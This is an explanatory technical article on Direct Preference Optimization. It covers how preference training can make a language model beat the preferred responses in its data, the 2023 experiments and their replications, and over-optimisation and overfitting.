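# Does preference training make language models better than the preferred answers in their data, and when does it go too far?

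## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and four meanings of "better than the data"

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. That one is the preferred response (many papers call it "chosen"), and the other is the rejected response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs, then repeatedly sample responses from the language model and train it to score well on that reward model. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the sampling. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and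 Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

The 2023 paper reported that, on a dialogue dataset, the trained model's answers beat those marked as preferred in the data, and that performance slipped slightly late in training. It seems odd for a model to outdo its own examples, and the late slip suggests that such training can go too far. How odd or worrying these results are depends on what the training loss rewards.

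### From comparisons to a loss

Preference training usually starts from a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate given responses by raising their probability. Later changes are measured against a frozen copy of this model, called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the model that generated the paired responses is not available, Rafailov and colleagues make a reference model by running SFT on the preferred responses alone.

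To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption about how people choose. DPO takes over the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

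Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Only the difference in rewards matters, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction. The derivation below relies on this.

The Bradley-Terry assumption limits which preferences the model can fit. If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, it implies that they prefer A to C exactly 90% of the time, because the log-odds add. Real raters may not follow this rule. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that preferences can break it even when they follow a consistent ordering, and that a larger network does not correct the poor fit.

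The other ingredient is a measure of how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from the reference model. The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) is the average, over responses sampled from the trained model, of the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

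It is zero when the two models agree. For a reference model that splits evenly between two responses and a trained model that splits 90 to 10, it comes to about 0.37. RLHF and DPO share one goal, which is to make the expected reward, minus β times this divergence, as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. A smaller β lets the model change more.

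The DPO loss follows from this goal in three steps. The first is to solve the maximisation on paper. Divide the objective by β, then add and subtract the logarithm of

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the trained model, minus the KL divergence between the trained model and one particular distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two distributions coincide, so that distribution is the optimum:

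$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. $Z(x)$ only makes the results add up to one. A smaller β makes this factor grow faster. A one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's relative odds by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

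Nobody can use this formula directly, since $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. The second step therefore turns it around and expresses the reward through the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The third step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The troublesome term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference, so the term cancels. What remains is a preference probability made entirely of quantities that a computer can evaluate. Write $y_w$ for the preferred and $y_l$ for the rejected response, and $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ between the probabilities that the trained model $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model give to a response. Choosing the model that makes the recorded preferences most likely then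 means minimising the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability of a response. This is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". A model's margin is the log of the ratio between its probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response, and the bracket equals β times the amount by which training has widened that margin. At the first step the trained and reference models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69.

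### What a training step does

The gradient, which gives the direction of each update, has three factors. The first raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected response, with equal weight. The second is β. The third is a weight for each pair, $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. This weight is large when the model orders the pair wrongly and small once the order is right. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and falls below 0.05 by the time the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected response's. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because a version without it could make the model degenerate. The weight never reaches zero, so pairs that the model already orders correctly still contribute updates in the same direction, though these become smaller and smaller.

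Two other methods use the same construction with different loss curves. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduces Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic curve with a squared error. The IPO loss is lowest when the margin has widened by a fixed amount, and it penalizes overshooting that target as much as falling short. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line as the preferred answer's lead grows and stays at zero once the lead is large enough.

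The SLiC loss described above is the version that later papers use in comparisons. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) originally applied the hinge to plain log-probabilities, without a reference model, and added an SFT term to keep the model close to its starting point. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family whose losses differ only in the choice of a convex function. Methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model are called direct alignment algorithms.

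### Four claims about improvement

Nothing in the DPO loss refers to the quality of a response that the model would write itself. The loss depends on probabilities of the two responses in each pair, and only relative to the reference model. People who say that preference training made a model "better" may therefore mean any of four things:

- The model beats its own starting point: a judge prefers its responses to the reference model's more often than not.
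- Its responses beat the preferred responses on average.
- Its responses beat the preferred responses on nearly every prompt.
- It gives the preferred responses a higher probability than the reference model did.

Claims that a model beats some set of responses are usually based on its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a comparison response. The judge may be a person or another model. The comparison also varies, so a win rate means very little unless the comparison is named. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues compared the model's responses with the preferred responses in the test data, but for summarisation they used human-written summaries that were not part of any preference pair.

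An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. Two form the preference pair. The other two are not in the data, and one is better than the preferred response while the other is worse than the rejected one. The table gives the probabilities under a starting model and three models that training might produce, with β set to 1 and ties counted as half a win.

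| | Starting model | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response, outside the data | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Preferred response | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Rejected response | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Worst response, outside the data | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Win rate against the starting model | 50% | 82.5% | 34.5% | 65% |
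| Win rate against the preferred response | 20% | 77.5% | 17.5% | 35% |

All three trained models have the same loss, because the loss depends only on how the probability of the preferred response compares with that of the rejected one before and after training. The starting model gave the preferred response half the probability of the rejected one, and each trained model gives it three times the probability of the rejected one. Yet the models differ in quality. Model A easily beats the preferred response, while Model B is worse than the starting model. Model C has tripled the probability of the preferred response and improved on the starting model, but it still loses to the preferred response about two times in three, since it mostly repeats that response or does worse. In Models A and B the preferred response has lost probability, which the literature calls likelihood displacement. In Model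 A, the lost probability went to better responses.

Wills and colleagues generalize this observation. They measure how often a trained model raises the probability of the better response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model, and prove that a loss close to its minimum guarantees a high score on this measure. Models A, B and C all score perfectly. Wills and colleagues also note that both responses may become less probable during training, and that a high score alone does not show that the model generates better responses.

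Preference training can fail even to make the model favour the preferred response over the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows this for IPO, whose target for the log-probability margin between the two responses is the reference model's margin plus a constant. If the reference model assigns the rejected response 100 times the probability of the preferred one, and the constant is 1, then a model with exactly zero loss still assigns the rejected response about 37 times the probability.

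A model can win on average without winning on nearly every prompt. One of the summarisation models of Zhao and colleagues won 85.5% of comparisons with human-written summaries, as judged by a ranking model, so it lost on roughly one prompt in seven. Human raters chose among four summaries for each of 100 documents, and they picked that model's summary 73% of the time and the human-written one 13% of the time. A win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win. A model that wins on 60 prompts out of 100 by one point of quality and loses on the other 40 by three points has a win rate of 60%, but its responses are on average 0.6 points worse.

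### Over-optimisation and overfitting

Over-optimisation occurs when further training improves the training objective but lowers the true quality of the responses. The term comes from RLHF, where the objective is the score from a learned reward model, an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear at first whether the idea applied, and Rafailov and colleagues left open whether the slight decline in their 2023 results was a case of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO, IPO and SLiC all over-optimise, though IPO is less prone to it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a well-known problem.

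Overfitting, by contrast, is a gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on held-out data, which opens when a model learns chance patterns in its sample. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain why DPO is prone to it. Suppose that 80% of people prefer one response to another, but the dataset records only one vote, for the preferred response. The observed preference is then 100%. Bradley-Terry can match this only with an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal model gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of β. New raters would choose the rejected response 20% of the time, which would raise the held-out loss. IPO is less extreme. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the preference is unanimous and the regularisation constant is 1, the optimal IPO model gives the preferred response a probability of 62%.

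The two failures can reinforce each other, since a penalty that no longer constrains the model lets it drift, but either can occur alone. If Model B behaved the same way on thousands of prompts, including prompts outside the training set, its loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.15 on both the training pairs and the held-out pairs. With no gap between the two losses, there would be no overfitting, but the responses would still have become worse. A model can also grow overconfident about which response in a pair is better, which raises its held-out loss, while the responses it writes keep improving.

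A loss curve is therefore a poor way to detect over-optimisation. In experiments with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found no strong relationship between the loss and the win rate. For DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly also had little or no relationship with the win rate. For IPO, the relationship was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

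## The 2023 experiments behind the claim

The claim that DPO can make a model better than its own training examples goes back to one dialogue experiment. Rafailov and colleagues used the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains about 170,000 conversations between a person and an automated assistant. Each conversation ends with two responses from a language model and a label showing which one a person preferred. The team used SFT to train Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred responses. The result was the reference model, and they ran DPO starting from it with β set to 0.1.

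They tested the model on held-out conversations consisting of a single human message. GPT-4 compared the model's answer with the response marked as preferred in the dataset. It saw the two in random order, wrote a one-sentence comparison and then named the more helpful one. Three baselines went through the same test:

- the reference model itself;
- the original Pythia-2.8B, with two example exchanges in its prompt;
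- "best of 128", which samples 128 responses from the reference model and keeps the one that a reward model, trained on the preference pairs, scores highest.

Best of 128 is a hard baseline to beat, but it takes too much compute for ordinary use because every query needs 128 responses. Rafailov and colleagues chose 128 because the gains from further sampling levelled off at roughly 64 to 128 responses.

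They repeated the comparison at several sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how random the output is. At 0 the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), and at 1 it samples from its unmodified probabilities. With each method at its best temperature, DPO matched or beat every baseline. The paper shows the dialogue win rates only as plotted curves. It describes DPO as the only "computationally efficient" method that improved on the preferred responses, so best of 128 may have improved on them too. The plot's caption omits that qualification and describes DPO as the only method that did.

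This comparison lacks a working version of standard RLHF, which usually trains models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The team tried a public model that others had trained with PPO on the same data, but they could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the original Pythia-2.8B, so they treated best of 128 as a rough stand-in. This probably overestimated PPO. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024), best of 128 won 63% of comparisons with the preferred responses in this dataset, and PPO won 52%. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) indirectly compares PPO and DPO on the same data. Its method won 57% of the time against PPO and about 55% against DPO, which would put DPO only slightly ahead of PPO.

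### The training curve

The paper discusses training speed in one sentence, which reports that DPO "converges to its best performance relatively quickly" and refers to a plot of the dialogue win rate during training. The text includes no number of steps and no slower method for comparison. The default batch held 64 pairs, so one pass through 170,000 conversations would take about 2,700 updates, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 150.

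In the caption, Rafailov and colleagues describe the model's lead over the dataset's preferred responses as "fairly stable" during training at different temperatures. But in their closing discussion, they point to a slight decrease in the same curve and ask whether it is over-optimisation. Readers cannot tell from the curve, because the paper does not report the training objective alongside the win rate for this run.

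The dip may also be noise. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the same data, used 256 responses per win rate. With that many, the 90% interval around a result near 50% extends about five points either way, so a slight fall between two checkpoints would be hard to tell from chance. Only later experiments, designed to follow quality through training, showed that the decline is real.

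The positive result also comes from only one model size and one value of β, and the paper reports no repeat of the dialogue run with a different random seed. For a simpler task, writing positive film reviews, the same team made 22 runs across methods and settings. The paper also reports each method at its best temperature, which slightly inflates every win rate if the same test prompts were used to pick the temperature and to measure the win rate.

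### Summaries, and a check on the judge

The summarisation experiment used Reddit posts. It started from a version of GPT-J, an open model, that others had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The preference pairs came from an earlier project on learning to summarise from human feedback. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. At temperature 0, PPO's best setting, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's declined much less.

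This is good evidence that DPO can compete with PPO, but it is only loosely relevant to whether a model beats the preferred responses in its training data, because the human-written summaries were not those responses. The lead also did not carry over to other texts. When Rafailov and colleagues gave the same model news articles instead of Reddit posts, it won only 36% of comparisons with the articles' reference summaries, while PPO won 26%.

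The team also compared GPT-4's judgments with people's. About two dozen volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a technical background, compared summaries from three sources with summaries from PPO at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same pairs with two prompts. In the simple prompt, the team asked which summary better covered the important points. In the concise prompt, they also asked GPT-4 to penalise irrelevant detail.

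| Win rate against PPO at temperature 0 | Human raters | GPT-4, concise prompt | GPT-4, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

GPT-4 ranked the three methods in the same order as the human raters did, and it agreed with individual raters about as often as they agreed with each other. In comparisons of DPO and PPO, GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed with a human rater 67% of the time, while two human raters agreed 65% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for human raters. The table supports that conclusion for ranking methods that differ widely.

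Agreement with human judges is weaker evidence of whether a win rate is above or below 50%. Two people agreed 65% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from coin flips, so a judge could match that rate without being very reliable. For the SFT model, the concise prompt gave a win rate 11 points below the human one. For DPO, changing the prompt turned a win into a loss. The human figure of 58% is also uncertain because it comes from only 272 judgements. Treating these as independent gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 64%, and the true interval is wider because most pairs of summaries received two judgements.

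According to the paper, the prompts gave different results because GPT-4, with the simple prompt, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. In this experiment the bias worked against DPO, and the team used the concise prompt for its main summarisation results. For dialogue, though, the team asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful, without mentioning concision. In three of the four dialogue examples the paper prints, DPO's response is much longer than the preferred one. A bias towards length could therefore have raised DPO's win rate in the experiment on which the claim depends, and the paper reports no human check of the dialogue judgements.

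Length alone is unlikely to explain the win rates. Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO and again had GPT-4 compare the resulting responses with the preferred ones. On the dialogue data, the penalty made responses significantly shorter, but the win rate rose slightly, within the margin of error. If GPT-4 had been rewarding only length, the win rate should have dropped.

### How good were the preferred responses?

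Rafailov and colleagues describe the source of the paired responses as a large but unknown language model. The paper that introduced the dataset, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), reports that nearly all the responses came from Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters. These models were almost 19 times the size of Pythia-2.8B. Some had no preference training, some had been trained with RLHF, and others generated several candidates (usually 16), from which a preference model picked the best.

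Beating the output of a much larger model is less impressive than it sounds, because "preferred" only means that a crowdworker liked one response better than a single alternative, and both could be poor. The labels were also noisy. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, so the researchers judged the preferred response to be the worse one in more than a third of pairs. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and note that workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

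About 44,000 of the 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues describe rank responses by harmlessness rather than helpfulness. Workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of two responses, and the other one serves as the preferred response in training. GPT-4 judged all the dialogue tests on helpfulness, so for these prompts its criterion differed from the one behind the labels. This mismatch could have raised or lowered DPO's win rate, because DPO learned from the same labels.

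The printed examples show how poor the dataset's preferred answers could be. When a user asks for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement, the preferred response expresses doubt that the assistant can write one and asks what the user wants to cover. DPO's model produced a long overview that called African Americans the dominant racial group in the United States at the time and ran on until it hit the length limit. GPT-4 chose the overview as more helpful. For a question asking for 7 plus 2, the preferred response is "11". DPO's model answered nine, then invented an "arithmetic-prefix method" for learning sums. GPT-4 chose 11 and called it accurate. In another case, DPO's model explained America's entry into the Second World War without mentioning Pearl Harbor. GPT-4 rightly preferred the dataset's answer, though that answer wrongly places the attack a month before the country officially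 entered the war.

These four hand-picked examples show that a response can be better than the preferred one and still be false, and that the judge makes mistakes in both directions, but they can't show how often either happens. A model could get a win rate above 50% on this dataset just by being more forthcoming than a hesitant assistant from 2022.

### Later tests on the same data

Several papers have since repeated the comparison, usually while proposing a rival to DPO. They include *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, *Cal-DPO* (2024), *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) and *KTO* (Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2024). All four used a version of GPT-4 as judge, but their results disagree.

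| Source | Test | DPO's win rate against preferred responses |
|---|---|---|
| *Cal-DPO* | Anthropic dialogue data | 59% |
| *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* | Anthropic dialogue data, Pythia-2.8B, temperature 0.75 | at least 50% |
| *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization* | helpfulness part of the dialogue data, Pythia-2.8B, temperature 0.8 | 37% |
| *KTO* | dialogue data mixed with two other datasets, Pythia from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters | below 50% |
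| *KTO* | same mixture, Llama with 13 and 30 billion parameters | 50% or more |

Results also differ for summaries. *Cal-DPO* reports that DPO won 58% of comparisons with the preferred summaries in the Reddit data, while *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization* reports 30.5%.

Researchers who propose a new method have little reason to tune the old one carefully, which makes the favourable results somewhat more persuasive than the unfavourable ones. One sign of this is that DPO improved less on its starting point, the SFT model, in the test where it scored 37% against the preferred responses. It won only 58% of comparisons with the SFT model there, compared with 69% of dialogue comparisons in the *Cal-DPO* test. The test with the lower gain also differed from the 2023 one in its set-up. It used conversations with several turns, left out the harmlessness data and changed the judge's prompt slightly.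 Weak tuning may explain part of the gap, but nobody has isolated the cause.

The negative result for Pythia in *KTO* comes from a harder test. People wrote many of the responses that Pythia was compared against, and GPT-4 judged harmlessness and conciseness as well as helpfulness. In this test, preference training added almost nothing to SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Only the larger Llama models, trained with DPO or a simplified form of PPO, matched or beat the responses in the data.

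*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) stays closer to the original set-up, using Pythia-2.8B and an adapted version of the official DPO code. It criticises the 2023 test for measuring only helpfulness, and instead prompts GPT-4o to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness together while ignoring length and writing style. On this test, both versions of its proposed method had higher win rates against the preferred responses than DPO did.

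The original finding has therefore held up in some repeats and failed in others. DPO can train a small model on this dataset to produce responses that GPT-4 favors over the dataset's preferred ones. But a different prompt for the judge, stronger comparison responses or a less successful training run may reverse the result.

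## How learning from comparisons can exceed the preferred responses

A model trained with DPO sometimes produces better responses than the preferred ones in its data, but not always. The theory behind DPO allows both outcomes. It depends on the difference between copying good answers and learning from comparisons what makes one answer better than another.

### The limit of imitation

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, SFT on the preferred responses produces a model that gives each answer exactly as often as it appears among those responses. The model's answers therefore have the same average quality as the preferred responses and win half of their comparisons with them.

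Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version of this limit in *Transcendence*. When several experts supply equal shares of the training data, a perfect imitator gets the average of their rewards, so it cannot outperform the best of them.

The proof assumes that the imitator samples from the probabilities it learned. At a low temperature it mostly gives the most probable answer, in effect taking a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues tested this with small chess models trained on records of human games. One model trained only on players rated up to 1000 and another trained only on players rated up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is often better than a typical player's move. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those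 players, and the team links such failures to a lack of diversity in the data.

An SFT model sampled at a low temperature can therefore beat the preferred responses, but only if the most common answer is good, a condition that preference training does not need.

### Three answers worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so its average reward is 0.70. Each preference pair consists of two answers drawn independently from the reference model, and a rater chooses between them according to the Bradley-Terry model. The rater picks A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time.

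The table compares the reference model, the preferred responses and the ideal DPO solution at three values of β. The ideal solution comes from the earlier formula, which weights each reference probability by exp(reward/β). The win rate is how often the same kind of rater would choose the model's response over a random preferred response. Figures are rounded.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | Win rate against preferred responses |
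|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 45% |
| Preferred responses, or a perfect copy of them | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 50% |
| DPO optimum, β = 5 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 47% |
| DPO optimum, β = 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 1.35 | 58% |
| DPO optimum, β = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 71% |

With β at 1, the DPO optimum clearly beats the preferred responses because it gives the best answer, A, more often than A appears among them. Every answer it gives was already in the data. Even a model that always answers A wins only 71% of the time against the preferred responses, because raters sometimes pick the worse answer and many of the preferred responses are also A.

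Copying can't change the model this much because it uses only the list of winners. C loses most of its comparisons with A and B, but the reference model produces it so often that it is still the most common winner. In general, a model that copies the winners perfectly multiplies each answer's reference probability by twice that answer's chance of beating a random answer from the reference model, so no answer's probability can more than double.

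DPO instead learns how far apart the answers are. Its loss on comparisons of A and B is lowest when their implicit rewards differ by 1, because that difference reproduces the 73% preference for A in the data. The data determine this difference, but the developer chooses β, which sets how strongly it shifts the model toward A. With β at 0.1, the model gives A almost every time.

With β at 5, the model improves on the reference model but still does worse than the preferred responses, because the penalty keeps it too close to its starting point. It does better than the preferred responses only when β is below about 2.6. At temperature 0, a model trained with β below about 2.2 always gives A, its most probable answer, whereas a perfect copy of the preferred responses would always give C, the worst of the three.

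### Starting from the preferred responses

In the 2023 dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained the reference model with SFT on the preferred responses. If SFT imitated those responses perfectly, the reference model in the example would start at an average reward of 0.95 instead of 0.70. The DPO optimum would then reach 1.08 with β at 5 and 1.54 with β at 1.

At any finite β, the ideal solution has a higher average reward than the preferred responses, provided the answers are not all equally good. The two averages are equal when 1/β is zero. As 1/β grows, the ideal solution's average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under that solution, which is then positive.

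This makes the 2023 result much less surprising. The set-up aimed to start the model at the level of the preferred responses, so any real improvement would put it ahead of them. Actual SFT models may start lower, since a small network copies a larger one imperfectly. That would help explain why, in one of the later tests, DPO improved on its SFT model but still lost to the preferred responses.

### What the argument assumes

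The form of the implicit reward does not itself restrict which preferences a model can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any reward function there is a model whose implicit reward differs from it by at most a constant for each prompt. That constant affects neither preferences nor the optimum. The argument depends on other conditions, and real training may violate all of them.

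The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single reward, so it cannot fit preferences that form a cycle. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example because accuracy decides one comparison and tone another. Raters may also disagree with one another, a problem discussed in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). A dataset in which half the raters like long answers and half dislike them can look the same as one in which nobody cares about length. Identifying the two groups requires rankings of three or more responses.

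There is some evidence that the Bradley-Terry model fits the dialogue data from the 2023 experiment poorly. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, relabelled the pairs with a judge model and trained two predictors of the labels. One scored each response separately, as Bradley-Terry requires, and predicted 81% of the labels correctly. The other read both responses together and predicted 85% correctly. Separate scoring worked slightly better on a second dataset, OpenAssistant, whose responses come in overall rankings.

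*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* derives the ideal solution by assuming that the dataset contains the actual share of people who prefer each response. Collecting only one vote per pair breaks this assumption and leads to the overfitting described earlier.

**The pairs cover every response, and the network can represent the optimum.** If no pair included C, the loss would not determine its probability. The network must also be able to shift the probabilities by the required amounts, which is difficult when it uses the same parameters for many prompts. Wills and colleagues cite 2026 work in which limits on the network prevent the implicit reward from matching the true one, even though Bradley-Terry holds.

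**The labels track quality.** DPO moves beyond the data in whatever direction the labels indicate. If raters reversed the three scores, so that they liked C best, the preferred responses would have an average true reward of 0.45, and the DPO optimum with β at 1 would have 0.26. The reference model, with no preference training, would have a higher average than both.

### Which methods aim at win rate

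Even when these assumptions hold, the ideal solution describes only the end point of training. Zhang and Ranganath examine whether lowering the loss also raises the win rate before that point.

They first ask which measures of quality preference data can justify. Such a measure should score an answer higher when people are more likely to prefer it. It should also weight answers by how often the model gives them, and weight prompts and comparison answers by how often they occur. They prove that only win rate meets these requirements, either as it is or with an increasing function applied to each preference probability. If that function is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the measure is average reward, apart from a constant. The last two columns of the table above therefore belong to the same family.

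Zhang and Ranganath then compare training methods on two properties.

| Method | Does a better value of the objective mean a higher win rate? | Does the optimum reach the highest possible win rate? |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | No | Yes |
| SFT on preferred responses | No | No |

The "yes" entries need a qualification, because RLHF and DPO both penalize moving away from the reference model. A better score on the RLHF objective can therefore come from a higher win rate (measured here in log-odds) or from a smaller divergence from the reference model. The optimal model has the highest win rate among models that are equally close to the reference model.

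DPO lacks the first property partly because it trains on a fixed set of pairs. A model can order those pairs better while giving more probability to bad answers outside them, as Model B did in the earlier four-answer example. Sampling fresh responses throughout training would not fully solve the problem, because the DPO loss measures how well the model's implicit rewards predict the raters' choices, and a model may improve at this without giving better answers.

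A lower DPO loss guarantees neither a higher win rate over the starting model nor a smaller divergence from it. Zhang and Ranganath show this with a case in which the starting model gives three responses, ordered from best to worst, probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. One trained model gives them 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33, and another gives them 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. With fresh samples and exact preference rates, the first trained model has a lower loss than the second (0.59 against 0.64), but it also has a lower win rate (69% against 70%) and has moved further from the starting model. The differences are tiny, but one counterexample is enough to rule out a guarantee. Zhang and Ranganath recommend using some measure other than the loss to choose when to stop training.

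They derive the exact gain from SFT on preferred responses when the model perfectly reproduces the distribution of those responses. Each response from the starting model has some chance of beating a random response from the same model. The trained model's win rate over the starting model is 50% plus twice the variance of these chances over the starting model's responses. In the three-answer example, the chances are 76%, 57% and 35%, so the win rate is 55%. The DPO optimum with β at 1 reaches 63%.

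This kind of SFT does not improve a model whose responses are all equally good. At most, it can give a model a win rate of two thirds against its original version, which requires raters who never err and responses that all differ in quality. In that case, the preferred response is the better of two draws from the original model, so it beats a third draw two thirds of the time.

To test how closely real training follows the theory, Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B with SFT, DPO and RLHF. They used the same judge model to label the pairs and evaluate the results, so a mismatch between the two could not distort the comparison. On the OpenAssistant data, SFT improved about as much as predicted. DPO matched its prediction when β was large but fell short when β was small, and RLHF fell well short. Replacing RLHF's learned reward model with the judge's preferences did not help.

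They attribute the shortfall to optimisation, because the training runs fail to reach the solution that the formula describes. For DPO, the shortfall appears at small values of β, where the formula predicts the largest gains. A calculation like the one for the three answers therefore shows what is possible in principle, but it predicts actual results less reliably as β shrinks.

### Two weak teachers

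In the three-answer example, the preferred responses were better on average than the model's own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the quality gap between two responses can improve a model even when both are worse than what it already writes. The paper's experiments with language models support this, as does a later test on reasoning tasks in *Decomposing the Delta* (2026). However, *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a case where such pairs made a stronger model worse.

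To explain the effect, Geng and colleagues prove a theorem about a much simpler learner, a logistic regression that sorts inputs into two classes. Each input is a point in $d$-dimensional space with random coordinates, and its correct label depends on which side of a flat boundary it lies. An arrow perpendicular to the boundary represents the truth, and each model has its own arrow. A model's error rate is the angle between its arrow and the truth divided by 180 degrees, so a model with 80% accuracy is 36 degrees off.

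Suppose a student with 80% accuracy learns from two teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy. For each input, the stronger teacher's label is treated as preferred and the weaker teacher's as rejected, even when the weaker teacher is right. Training raises the log probability of the preferred label and lowers that of the rejected label by the same amount. When the teachers agree, these changes cancel. When they disagree, the student moves, on average, in the direction given by scaling both teachers' vectors to length one and subtracting the weaker teacher's from the stronger teacher's.

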